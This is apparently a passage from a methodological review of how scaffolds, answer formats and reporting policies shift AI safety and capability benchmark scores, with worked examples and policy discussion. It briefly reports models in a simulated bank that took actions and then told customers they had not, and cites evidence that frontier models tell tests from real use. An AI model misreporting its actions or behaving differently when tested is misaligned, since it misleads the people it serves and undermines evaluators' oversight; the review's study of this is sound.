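Map-reduce may lower scores because its sub-questions produce answers that match none of the options in the final step. This is more likely than the explanation in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's summary of the study's first version, which attributes the drop to map-reduce making questions open-ended. Open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while map-reduce lowered them. The summary also put the format gap on BBQ at 16.2 points, which the October 2026 revision of the paper corrects to 4.8.

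A direct test suggests that the missing options caused part of the loss. Gringras added them to every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. This recovered about 60 per cent of the combined loss, ranging from 91 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4. The instruction may also have helped, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from the missing options.

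### Opposite effects that cancel

The sycophancy results show how an average can hide large effects. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not side with the user. The first two columns cover 500 questions, and the last two cover the 70 sycophancy questions in the format experiment.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | With options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
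| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| Average | 33.8 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 53.3 |

Map-reduce lowered Opus's sycophancy score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. The five changes almost cancel, so the average moves by less than half a point, and a reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that map-reduce has no effect.

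Map-reduce also made the models' scores more alike. With direct answers the scores spanned 38 points, but under map-reduce four of the five were within 4 points of one another. For those four, the score seems to reflect the scaffold more than the model. One possible reason is that splitting up the question can leave out the user's opinion. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about twice as often as Llama's did. When they mentioned them, 19 per cent of Opus's final answers resisted the user, compared with 46 per cent when they did not. But these details may have come up in the questions that most invited agreement, so this comparison does not establish the cause.

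The effect of changing the format also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points when the questions were multiple-choice and trailed it by 15 when they were open-ended. With 70 questions, chance could explain part of either lead, but it is much less likely to explain the 30-point swing.

In the study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent. The scaffold figure counts only a scaffold's average effect over all models and benchmarks, so opposite effects cancel out here too. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA still varied by 47.5 points between configurations.

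### The specification curve

A specification curve tests whether a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists defensible options for each choice, runs every combination on the same data and sorts the estimates by size. Gringras varied three choices: whether to include all the benchmarks or leave out one of two specific ones, whether to include all the models or leave out one of two specific ones, and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or exclude them. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses.

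Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 analyses, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73. A broader specification curve varied nine choices and included map-reduce in 256 analyses, and the loss was significant in 91 per cent of them. These analyses use the same responses, so they are not independent confirmations.

The 18 analyses are also a weaker robustness check than they appear, because the only benchmarks they leave out are sycophancy and XSTest with OR-Bench, where map-reduce did no harm on average. Leaving out TruthfulQA instead would have cut the overall loss from 7.3 points to roughly 2. The analyses show that the result does not depend on how the analyst treats unreadable answers or on including Opus, which Gringras had used to build the test software, but they don't establish that map-reduce is harmful on safety benchmarks in general.

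A specification curve also cannot reveal an error that all its analyses share. In a side experiment, a marking program sometimes read the word "I" as an answer letter, which widened the gap between two agent frameworks to 48 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

### Bias scores under 22 prompts

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, a benchmark of whether models recognise when they should treat groups differently. They presented the answer options in 11 ways, including leaving them out, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. They ran each of the 22 resulting prompts five times.

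Across models and question categories, differences between prompts accounted for a median of 55 per cent of the variation in scores on BBQ questions with a clear answer and 61 per cent on ambiguous ones. The rest was variation between reruns of the same prompt. For the two Difference-Awareness scores, the median shares between prompts were 85 and 90 per cent.

Even if the prompt had no effect, about 19 per cent of the variation would lie between prompts by chance, so these shares should be compared with that baseline. They also depend on how much the results vary when the same prompt is rerun. The two Ministral models ran at a temperature of 0.05, so their reruns were probably almost identical, and even a tiny prompt effect could account for nearly all the variation. The shares show that the prompt has a real effect, but not that the effect is large.

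BBQ's bias scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias in either direction. On physical-appearance questions that have a clear answer, GLM 4.7 Flash scored 0.122 with one prompt and −0.002 with another. Tang and colleagues count this as a reversal of direction, but the second score is practically zero. In every BBQ reversal they list, one of the two scores is within 0.012 of zero. These results better support the conclusion that a model can look biased with one prompt and neutral with another. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest and highest scores listed always have the same sign, though some double in size. Sonnet's score on ambiguous questions about age, for example, ranged from 0.19 to 0.39.

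Tang and colleagues call these changes superficial, which is true of replacing letters with numbers but not of removing the options or asking for reasons first.

As an alternative, they propose watching how a model behaves in conversation, for example whether it backs down less often when told it is a Black physician than when told it is a White one. They used the same prompt format throughout and argue that the format's effect cancels out when they subtract one result from the other. That holds only if the format affects the results for both identities equally, and testing this would require more than one format.

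### Banking rules in five scaffolds

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested the actions models took rather than their answers. Four open-weight models acted as assistants in a simulated bank, each handling the same 156 cases in five scaffolds. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model broke no rules and took every required action.

| | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
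|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Qwen came first when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions and last when it had to search for the bank's rules. Its scores differed significantly between scaffolds and those of DeepSeek V4.1 did not, but this does not establish that scaffolds affect the two models differently. The direct test of the model-by-scaffold interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which Huyut rightly calls suggestive. Even "suggestive" may slightly overstate the evidence, because the test treats the 156 cases as independent when they are variations on 39 situations.

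Some failures reflected a lack of ability. Customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, but the models often miscounted the days and handled only 67 to 71 per cent of these cases correctly, whatever the scaffold. A compliance score that includes these cases partly measures date arithmetic, and a separate competency score would reveal this.

The scoring method also mattered. In 26 per cent of the cases with a violation, the model took an action and then told the customer it had not. An evaluator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so Huyut scored the log of actions.

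### What kind of change did each study make?

*EconEvals* seems to contradict these results. Fish and colleagues asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and worked out the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. They added a sentence giving the user's name and tested 36 names with six models. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variance in the litmus score, and the name explained 0.31 per cent, which was not significant.

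This figure can't be compared with those of Tang and colleagues, because they calculated variance within one model at a time. Suppose that differences between models contribute a variance of 9, differences between prompts 0.09 and reruns 0.01. The prompt then explains 1 per cent of the total variance but 90 per cent of the variance within a model.

The studies also changed different things:

| | What changed | What this could alter |
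|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | The user's name | Nothing that bears on the choice |
| Tang and colleagues | How options appear, and whether reasons come first | The available answers, and reasoning before the answer |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, format | Options or an open question | The available answers, and the marking |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scaffolds | Tools, a critic, or separate sub-questions | Instructions, and what each call can see |
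| Huyut | Access to rules, memory, and review of actions | What the model knows, and which actions go through |

A user's name should not affect a choice about interest, so Fish and colleagues' result is good evidence that this tendency is stable when an irrelevant detail changes. They also reversed the order of the two options in half of the queries, which averages out any preference for the first one. They did not test whether the score holds with a different answer format or a scaffold.

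### What can a developer or regulator infer?

A safety score supports a claim about the model in the condition the evaluator tested. An ability score from a weak scaffold is some evidence of the model's minimum ability, since a better scaffold may reveal more. A safety score from one condition sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the model's safety in another. Across the four benchmarks, Opus gave safe answers 85 per cent of the time when queried directly and 70 per cent under map-reduce, so it could pass a regulator's threshold in one condition and fail it in the other.

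An observed failure generalizes to other conditions better than a failure rate does. If a model breaks a rule in a test, it can do so in at least that condition, and the developer has a reason to look for the same failure in the deployed system. Finding no failures in a direct test is much weaker evidence about how the model behaves as an agent with tools.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from testing the model in the scaffold that people will use. Huyut argues that banks should validate the model and scaffold together, and notes that US guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. Gringras proposes that evaluators report scores with and without answer options, and trace which instructions and options reach each model call. Tracing can reveal an obvious mismatch, but it can't guarantee that the model will behave the same way. The critic scaffold,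 for example, kept the whole question and still lowered BBQ scores.

None of these studies tested whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals. Tests of those behaviours may be more or less sensitive to the evaluation condition than tests of bias and sycophancy. Gringras cites evidence that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which would make the test setting part of the evaluation condition.

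A developer who claims that a score carries over to a new condition should show that any change for that model falls within a small margin set in advance. This takes more data than a typical benchmark provides. Gringras conservatively calculates that 500 questions per condition give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 points from a score of 90 per cent. A test of that size could easily miss a drop of 3 or 4 points and show "no significant change".

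## Should evaluators fix one condition, average over many or report the best?

The choice depends on what the score should describe and which mistake would be worse. Researchers comparing models need results from several conditions, the same for every model. Buyers need results at the prices they would pay, and anyone enforcing a safety threshold needs the best result that serious effort can produce. The top-scoring model can differ between these approaches, even with the same data.

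### What counts as one entry?

Whether a scaffold's effect counts as error depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model alone or the system that people will use. Zhang and colleagues point out that readers use the same agent score to compare models, track the field's progress and choose an agent to deploy. They argue that the reported score suits only the choice of an agent, because the model and the scaffold produced it together. Even then, whoever deploys the agent has to use the scaffold that the evaluator tested.

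A leaderboard's publisher decides what is being measured by choosing what counts as one entry. In April 2026, the top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which ranks performance on professional work, were GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting (1,777 points), GPT-5.5 at "high" (1,757) and Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort (1,753). Claude ranked third, but it would have ranked second if each model had only one entry.

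All three ran in the company's own scaffold, Stirrup. Reasoning effort was therefore part of the object being measured, while the scaffold was part of the test condition. The same page listed finished chatbots separately, and there the object was the whole product. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) counts 605 configurations, or separately listed model settings, in Artificial Analysis' data.

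Each developer names its own effort settings, so settings with similar names may not involve similar effort. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 4.8 at "max" one point ahead of GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" on its overall index. Both are high-effort settings, but the two models may not have been compared at equal effort.

### Two models in three scaffolds

Two invented models, Larch and Willow, are tested on a benchmark of 60 short tasks and 40 long ones. Both attempt every task in three scaffolds, which cost $0.10, $0.50 and $2 per task. The table shows how many tasks each model solves in each scaffold, assuming no random variation.

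| | Basic, $0.10 | Medium, $0.50 | Full, $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, short tasks | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Larch, long tasks | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Larch, all tasks | 52 | 60 | 64 |
| Willow, short tasks | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Willow, long tasks | 2 | 14 | 36 |
| Willow, all tasks | 44 | 56 | 78 |

An evaluator could report these results in at least five ways (scores in per cent):

| Policy | Larch | Willow | Leader |
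|---|---|---|---|
| One standard condition (Medium) | 60 | 56 | Larch |
| Average of the three conditions | 58.7 | 59.3 | Willow |
| Best result found | 64 | 78 | Willow |
| Curve over cost | 52, 60, 64 | 44, 56, 78 | Larch at $0.10 and $0.50, Willow at $2 |
| Removal of items that behave differently | 80 | 70 | Larch |

The last policy removes the long tasks, which show differential item functioning (DIF) across conditions. They become much easier relative to the short tasks as the scaffold improves.

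### Shared conditions for research

Testing every model under one standard condition takes fewer runs than averaging over many, and it removes any effect that is the same for every model. It doesn't remove model-by-condition interactions, so the ranking can depend on which condition is chosen. Larch leads Willow by 4 points with the Medium scaffold, but Willow leads by 14 points with the Full scaffold. Similarly, on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved more tasks than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but far fewer in PI.

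It is also hard to say what makes two conditions the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* promises identical conditions for all models. But models without reasoning run at temperature 0 and may write up to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models run at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value, and may write as many tokens as their developers allow. The same rule therefore gives reasoning models different token limits. This is sensible, because a single low limit would cut off models that reason at length, but it may give an advantage to developers who allow longer outputs.

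Zhang and colleagues accept a single shared scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but object that its design choices will suit some models better than others. One of their examples is weaker than it looks. Adding a search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points, which they say was enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they treat this as an interaction. But with gains this similar, the two models can change places only if they started within about 0.1 points of each other or if only one of them has the tool, and a shared scaffold would prevent the second case.

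According to Zhang and colleagues, the other valid design is to run every model in every scaffold and report how much of the variance in scores comes from models, from scaffolds and from the interaction between them. They also want evaluators to count how often pairs of models swap ranks between scaffolds. When frontier models of similar ability do long tasks, they expect scaffolds and interactions together to account for more of the variance than models do.

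Such a result would not by itself make rankings unreliable. For Larch and Willow, the scaffolds' average effect accounts for 79 per cent of the variance, the interaction between model and scaffold for 20 per cent, and the models' average difference for 0.1 per cent. The scaffolds' average effect cancels whenever both models use the same scaffold, but the interaction remains and reverses their order.

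Averaging over several conditions reduces the influence of any one of them. For question wording, Jo and Wilson give this policy a precise basis by defining a model's true performance on a question as its expected performance over all natural ways of asking it. Under this definition, the effects of individual wordings average to zero. In 38 of 56 model-task combinations, the benchmark's original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings.

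Jo and Wilson acknowledge that nobody can in practice know "all natural ways" of wording a question, so they average over rewordings that a language model or a set of rules generates. The result strictly describes performance on the generated set, which is a reasonable substitute when every rewording keeps the question's meaning. Scaffolds have no obvious equivalent, because they differ in tools, cost and purpose, and new ones keep appearing.

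The weights can therefore change which model scores higher. With equal weights, Willow leads Larch by 0.7 points. If the weights match a population in which 50 per cent of users have the Basic scaffold, 30 per cent the Medium and 20 per cent the Full, Larch leads by 56.8 to 54.4. Either average is defensible if the evaluator says which population it represents, though it may not match the results that a user with only one scaffold would get.

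For a research comparison, the best compromise is usually to run all the models in the same set of conditions and report both the average and the separate results. Averaging makes the ranking depend less on one scaffold, as Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates imply, and the separate results show where the order reverses. If the only question is whether a new training method improved one model, a single standard condition may be enough, provided the two versions respond to it in the same way.

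### Curves for buyers

A buyer has to weigh success against cost, so a curve showing the success rate at each budget is more useful than a single score. Suppose Larch and Willow cost the same in any given scaffold. Per 100 tasks, moving Larch from Basic to Medium adds 8 solved tasks for an extra $40, or $5 each. Switching from Larch in Medium to Willow in Full adds 18 for an extra $150, or $8.33 each. A company that values a solved task at less than $5 should use Larch in Basic, and one that values it at more than $8.33 should use Willow in Full. Between those values, Larch in Medium is the best choice.

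Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of this kind, with its overall index on one axis and cost per task on the other. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a version in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 for about $0.028 per task. Some models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and the models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3. A ranking by score alone would not show these differences in cost.

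The main weakness of this policy is that it gives no overall winner when the curves cross. The curves also depend on whether resource use is measured in dollars, tokens or time. A price cut moves a model's curve when it is plotted against dollars but not against tokens, and faster service moves it only when it is plotted against running time. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks and accounts for discounts on repeated input, so a change in those discounts can move a model on the chart even if its answers stay the same.

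Most published charts also have too few points per model. A single point shows the cost and score of one configuration, but not what the same model would score with half the budget. A curve measured in one scaffold may not hold in another, so a buyer who already has a scaffold should test the leading candidates in it.

### The best result for safety thresholds

Now suppose a developer has to take extra precautions with any model that can solve at least 75 per cent of the tasks. Willow can, but only in the Full scaffold. Its score in the Medium scaffold and its average score are both below the threshold. If missing a dangerous ability is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, the evaluator should look for the best result.

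METR follows a version of this policy. It summarises its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first try a new model on a small development set, choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run each task in a separate test set six times and check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

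The separate test set avoids the upward bias from picking the highest of several noisy scores. If all the scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average, and the highest of twenty will be about 5.6 points too high.

METR's original paper on time horizons described its results as a reasonable lower bound and said that some models might be somewhat more capable than they appeared. The reasoning is that success is better evidence about ability than failure. The bound accounts only for ability that the evaluator failed to bring out. An estimate can still be too high by chance, and METR (2026) warned in January that many readers overstate the precision of its time horizons. Its error bars have typically spanned a factor of about two in each direction.

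Lower bounds can't rank models unless they are about equally tight. As *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original paper and did less for the others. If we call the gap between a model's best achievable score and its measured score its shortfall, then

true lead of A over B = measured lead + shortfall of A − shortfall of B

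Suppose an evaluator tries Larch in all three scaffolds but Willow only in Basic and Medium. The best results are 64 for Larch and 56 for Willow. Both are correct lower bounds, and Larch appears to lead by 8 points. But Larch's shortfall is 0 and Willow's is 22. Larch's true lead is therefore 8 + 0 − 22 = −14 points, so Willow is the better model.

Putting the same effort into every model makes the comparison fairer, but some models' scores may still fall further below their best possible score than others'. On the harder questions in the GAIA experiment, switching among the same three scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's score far more than GPT-5.5's.

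A lower bound is also better evidence that a model has reached a threshold than that it remains below one. If precautions apply from 75, a reliable score of 78 justifies them, since better elicitation could only raise the score. A score of 56 does not show that the model is safe. To conclude that, the evaluator needs to add a margin for ability that testing may have missed, based for instance on how much similar models gained from further work on their scaffolds.

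It is hard to establish how large that margin should be. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small losses can multiply. If each of nine choices preserves 90 per cent of a model's performance and the losses are independent, only 39 per cent remains. The paper also traces a published SWE-bench Verified score of 80.8 per cent down to 9.9 per cent through nine downgrades. This second example is a poor guide to the margin, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to older models.

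The best-result policy is harder to apply because a company advertising a model benefits from trying many scaffolds, while one hoping to stay below a safety threshold benefits from trying few. A best result therefore means little unless evaluators also report how many conditions they tried, how long they spent on each model and what budget they allowed.

### Removing items that behave differently

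If an evaluator keeps only the items that work alike in every condition, the scores are easier to compare. Without the long tasks, Larch scores 80 per cent and Willow 70 in all three scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold no longer affects the scores. But the benchmark also no longer measures whether a model can complete long tasks, which is the main difference between these two models. If the safety threshold stayed at 75 per cent, the evaluator would now flag Larch and clear Willow.

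Psychometricians call this kind of loss construct underrepresentation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes it as the risk that a test misses relevant parts of the ability it should measure, and recommends that researchers work out what belongs to the ability before they write the test. This would also help an evaluator decide which items to remove. If an item looks harder only because of faulty marking, the evaluator should correct or drop it. But a long task that a model can complete only with better tools may belong in the benchmark.

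Removing an item is therefore a good policy when the cause of its shift lies outside the construct. Otherwise, the evaluator can use the stable items as anchors and report the others separately. Removing every fragile item would be even worse, because those items best distinguish similar models.

### What do published evaluations disclose?

Readers can choose between these policies only if they know the conditions behind each score, and most published papers omit some of those conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract what each paper disclosed. The table shows the percentage of full-text papers that disclosed each setting, among those to which it applied.

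| Setting | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4 |
| Tool use | 5.6 |
| Every applicable setting of the model | 1.2 |

The last figure is so low partly because a paper counts only if it discloses every setting. If six settings applied to every paper and half of the papers disclosed each one independently, only 1.6 per cent would disclose all six. Some researchers who gave a model no tools may also have seen no need to say so. The figure for reasoning is more worrying, because switching reasoning on can change a mathematics score a great deal. The share of papers disclosing every setting rose from 0.6 per cent in 2023 to 3 per cent in 2026.

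Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate how outdated the tested models were. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's main model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

That gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the gap was 3.52. Researchers who state the date may also choose newer models, so 3.52 may be too low for the whole literature. The evidence that papers tend to test older or weaker models is strong, but the size of the gap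 is uncertain.

These omissions matter more when authors draw broad conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts state findings about AI in general rather than the models tested. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that includes the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting, the tools and the scaffold. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it.

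Zhang and colleagues go further for agents, arguing that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the evaluator discloses the scaffold. Official guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. One response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for treating the scaffold as an evaluation setting and for covering limits on tokens, time and cost. The international measurement network's July guidance, NAAIMES (2026), refers evaluators to that NIST document and to a METR protocol for advice on scaffold design.

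Disclosure is most useful when readers can find it easily. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reports one auditor's scores for how well twelve papers and their code repositories disclosed details such as the system prompt and the software container. The auditor had planned to cover fifteen papers. For two of the twelve, the online conversion of the paper failed, so the auditor scored only the abstract and repository, and may have marked details as missing that were in the full paper.

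Good disclosure also helps readers see when scores should not be compared directly. Lin and Lin collected developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, and for one check they removed 38 benchmarks because the reported scores came from conflicting protocols. They needed records of the protocols to run that check.

### What would make two conditions equivalent?

A difference between two conditions may not matter, but to treat them as equivalent, an evaluator needs evidence that scores from both support the same conclusion about the construct. Benchmark papers often lack such evidence even for a single condition. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests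 to compare results.

Evaluators can separately measure the skills a benchmark is not meant to test. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required structured answers, which can be difficult for a model to produce. They recommend testing format-following separately and allowing retries. An evaluator could ask trivially easy questions in each format being compared. If a model fails many of them in only one format, the two conditions are not equivalent for that model, and the cause is probably not its knowledge of the subject.

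Broader arguments that two conditions are equivalent depend on what validity means. Freiesleben compares three accounts of validity. The paper concerns single benchmarks, but each account suggests a different way to test for equivalence.

Borsboom defends a causal account of validity, on which a test is valid if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in the scores. Two conditions would then be equivalent if the same ability produced the answers in both. Evidence could come from records of how the model reached its answers, or from experiments on its internal workings. Freiesleben doubts that researchers can yet do this for broad abilities such as reasoning, because they have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviour such as addition.

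Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. Scores from two conditions should therefore correlate with other tests in the same way if they measure the same construct. Suppose mathematics scores correlate most with factual recall when models answer immediately, but most with logic when they reason first. The two conditions would then probably measure different abilities, even if the model rankings were similar.

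This test suits AI models because evaluators can easily run one model on many benchmarks. But the strong general factor will make most correlations high in both conditions, so the evaluator has to predict in advance which correlations should be higher than others, and needs enough unrelated models to detect the difference. Even if the correlations match, the scores may not be on the same scale.

In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion someone wants to draw. Freiesleben objects that this says too little about what the construct is, but it may be the most practical of the three accounts for a buyer or regulator with a specific decision to make. For example, a company might use coding scores to predict how often its engineers will accept a model's changes. If the engineers accept 45 per cent of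 changes from models that score 60 in one scaffold, but only 30 per cent from models that score 60 in another, the company cannot treat the scores as interchangeable, even if both scaffolds rank the models in the same order.
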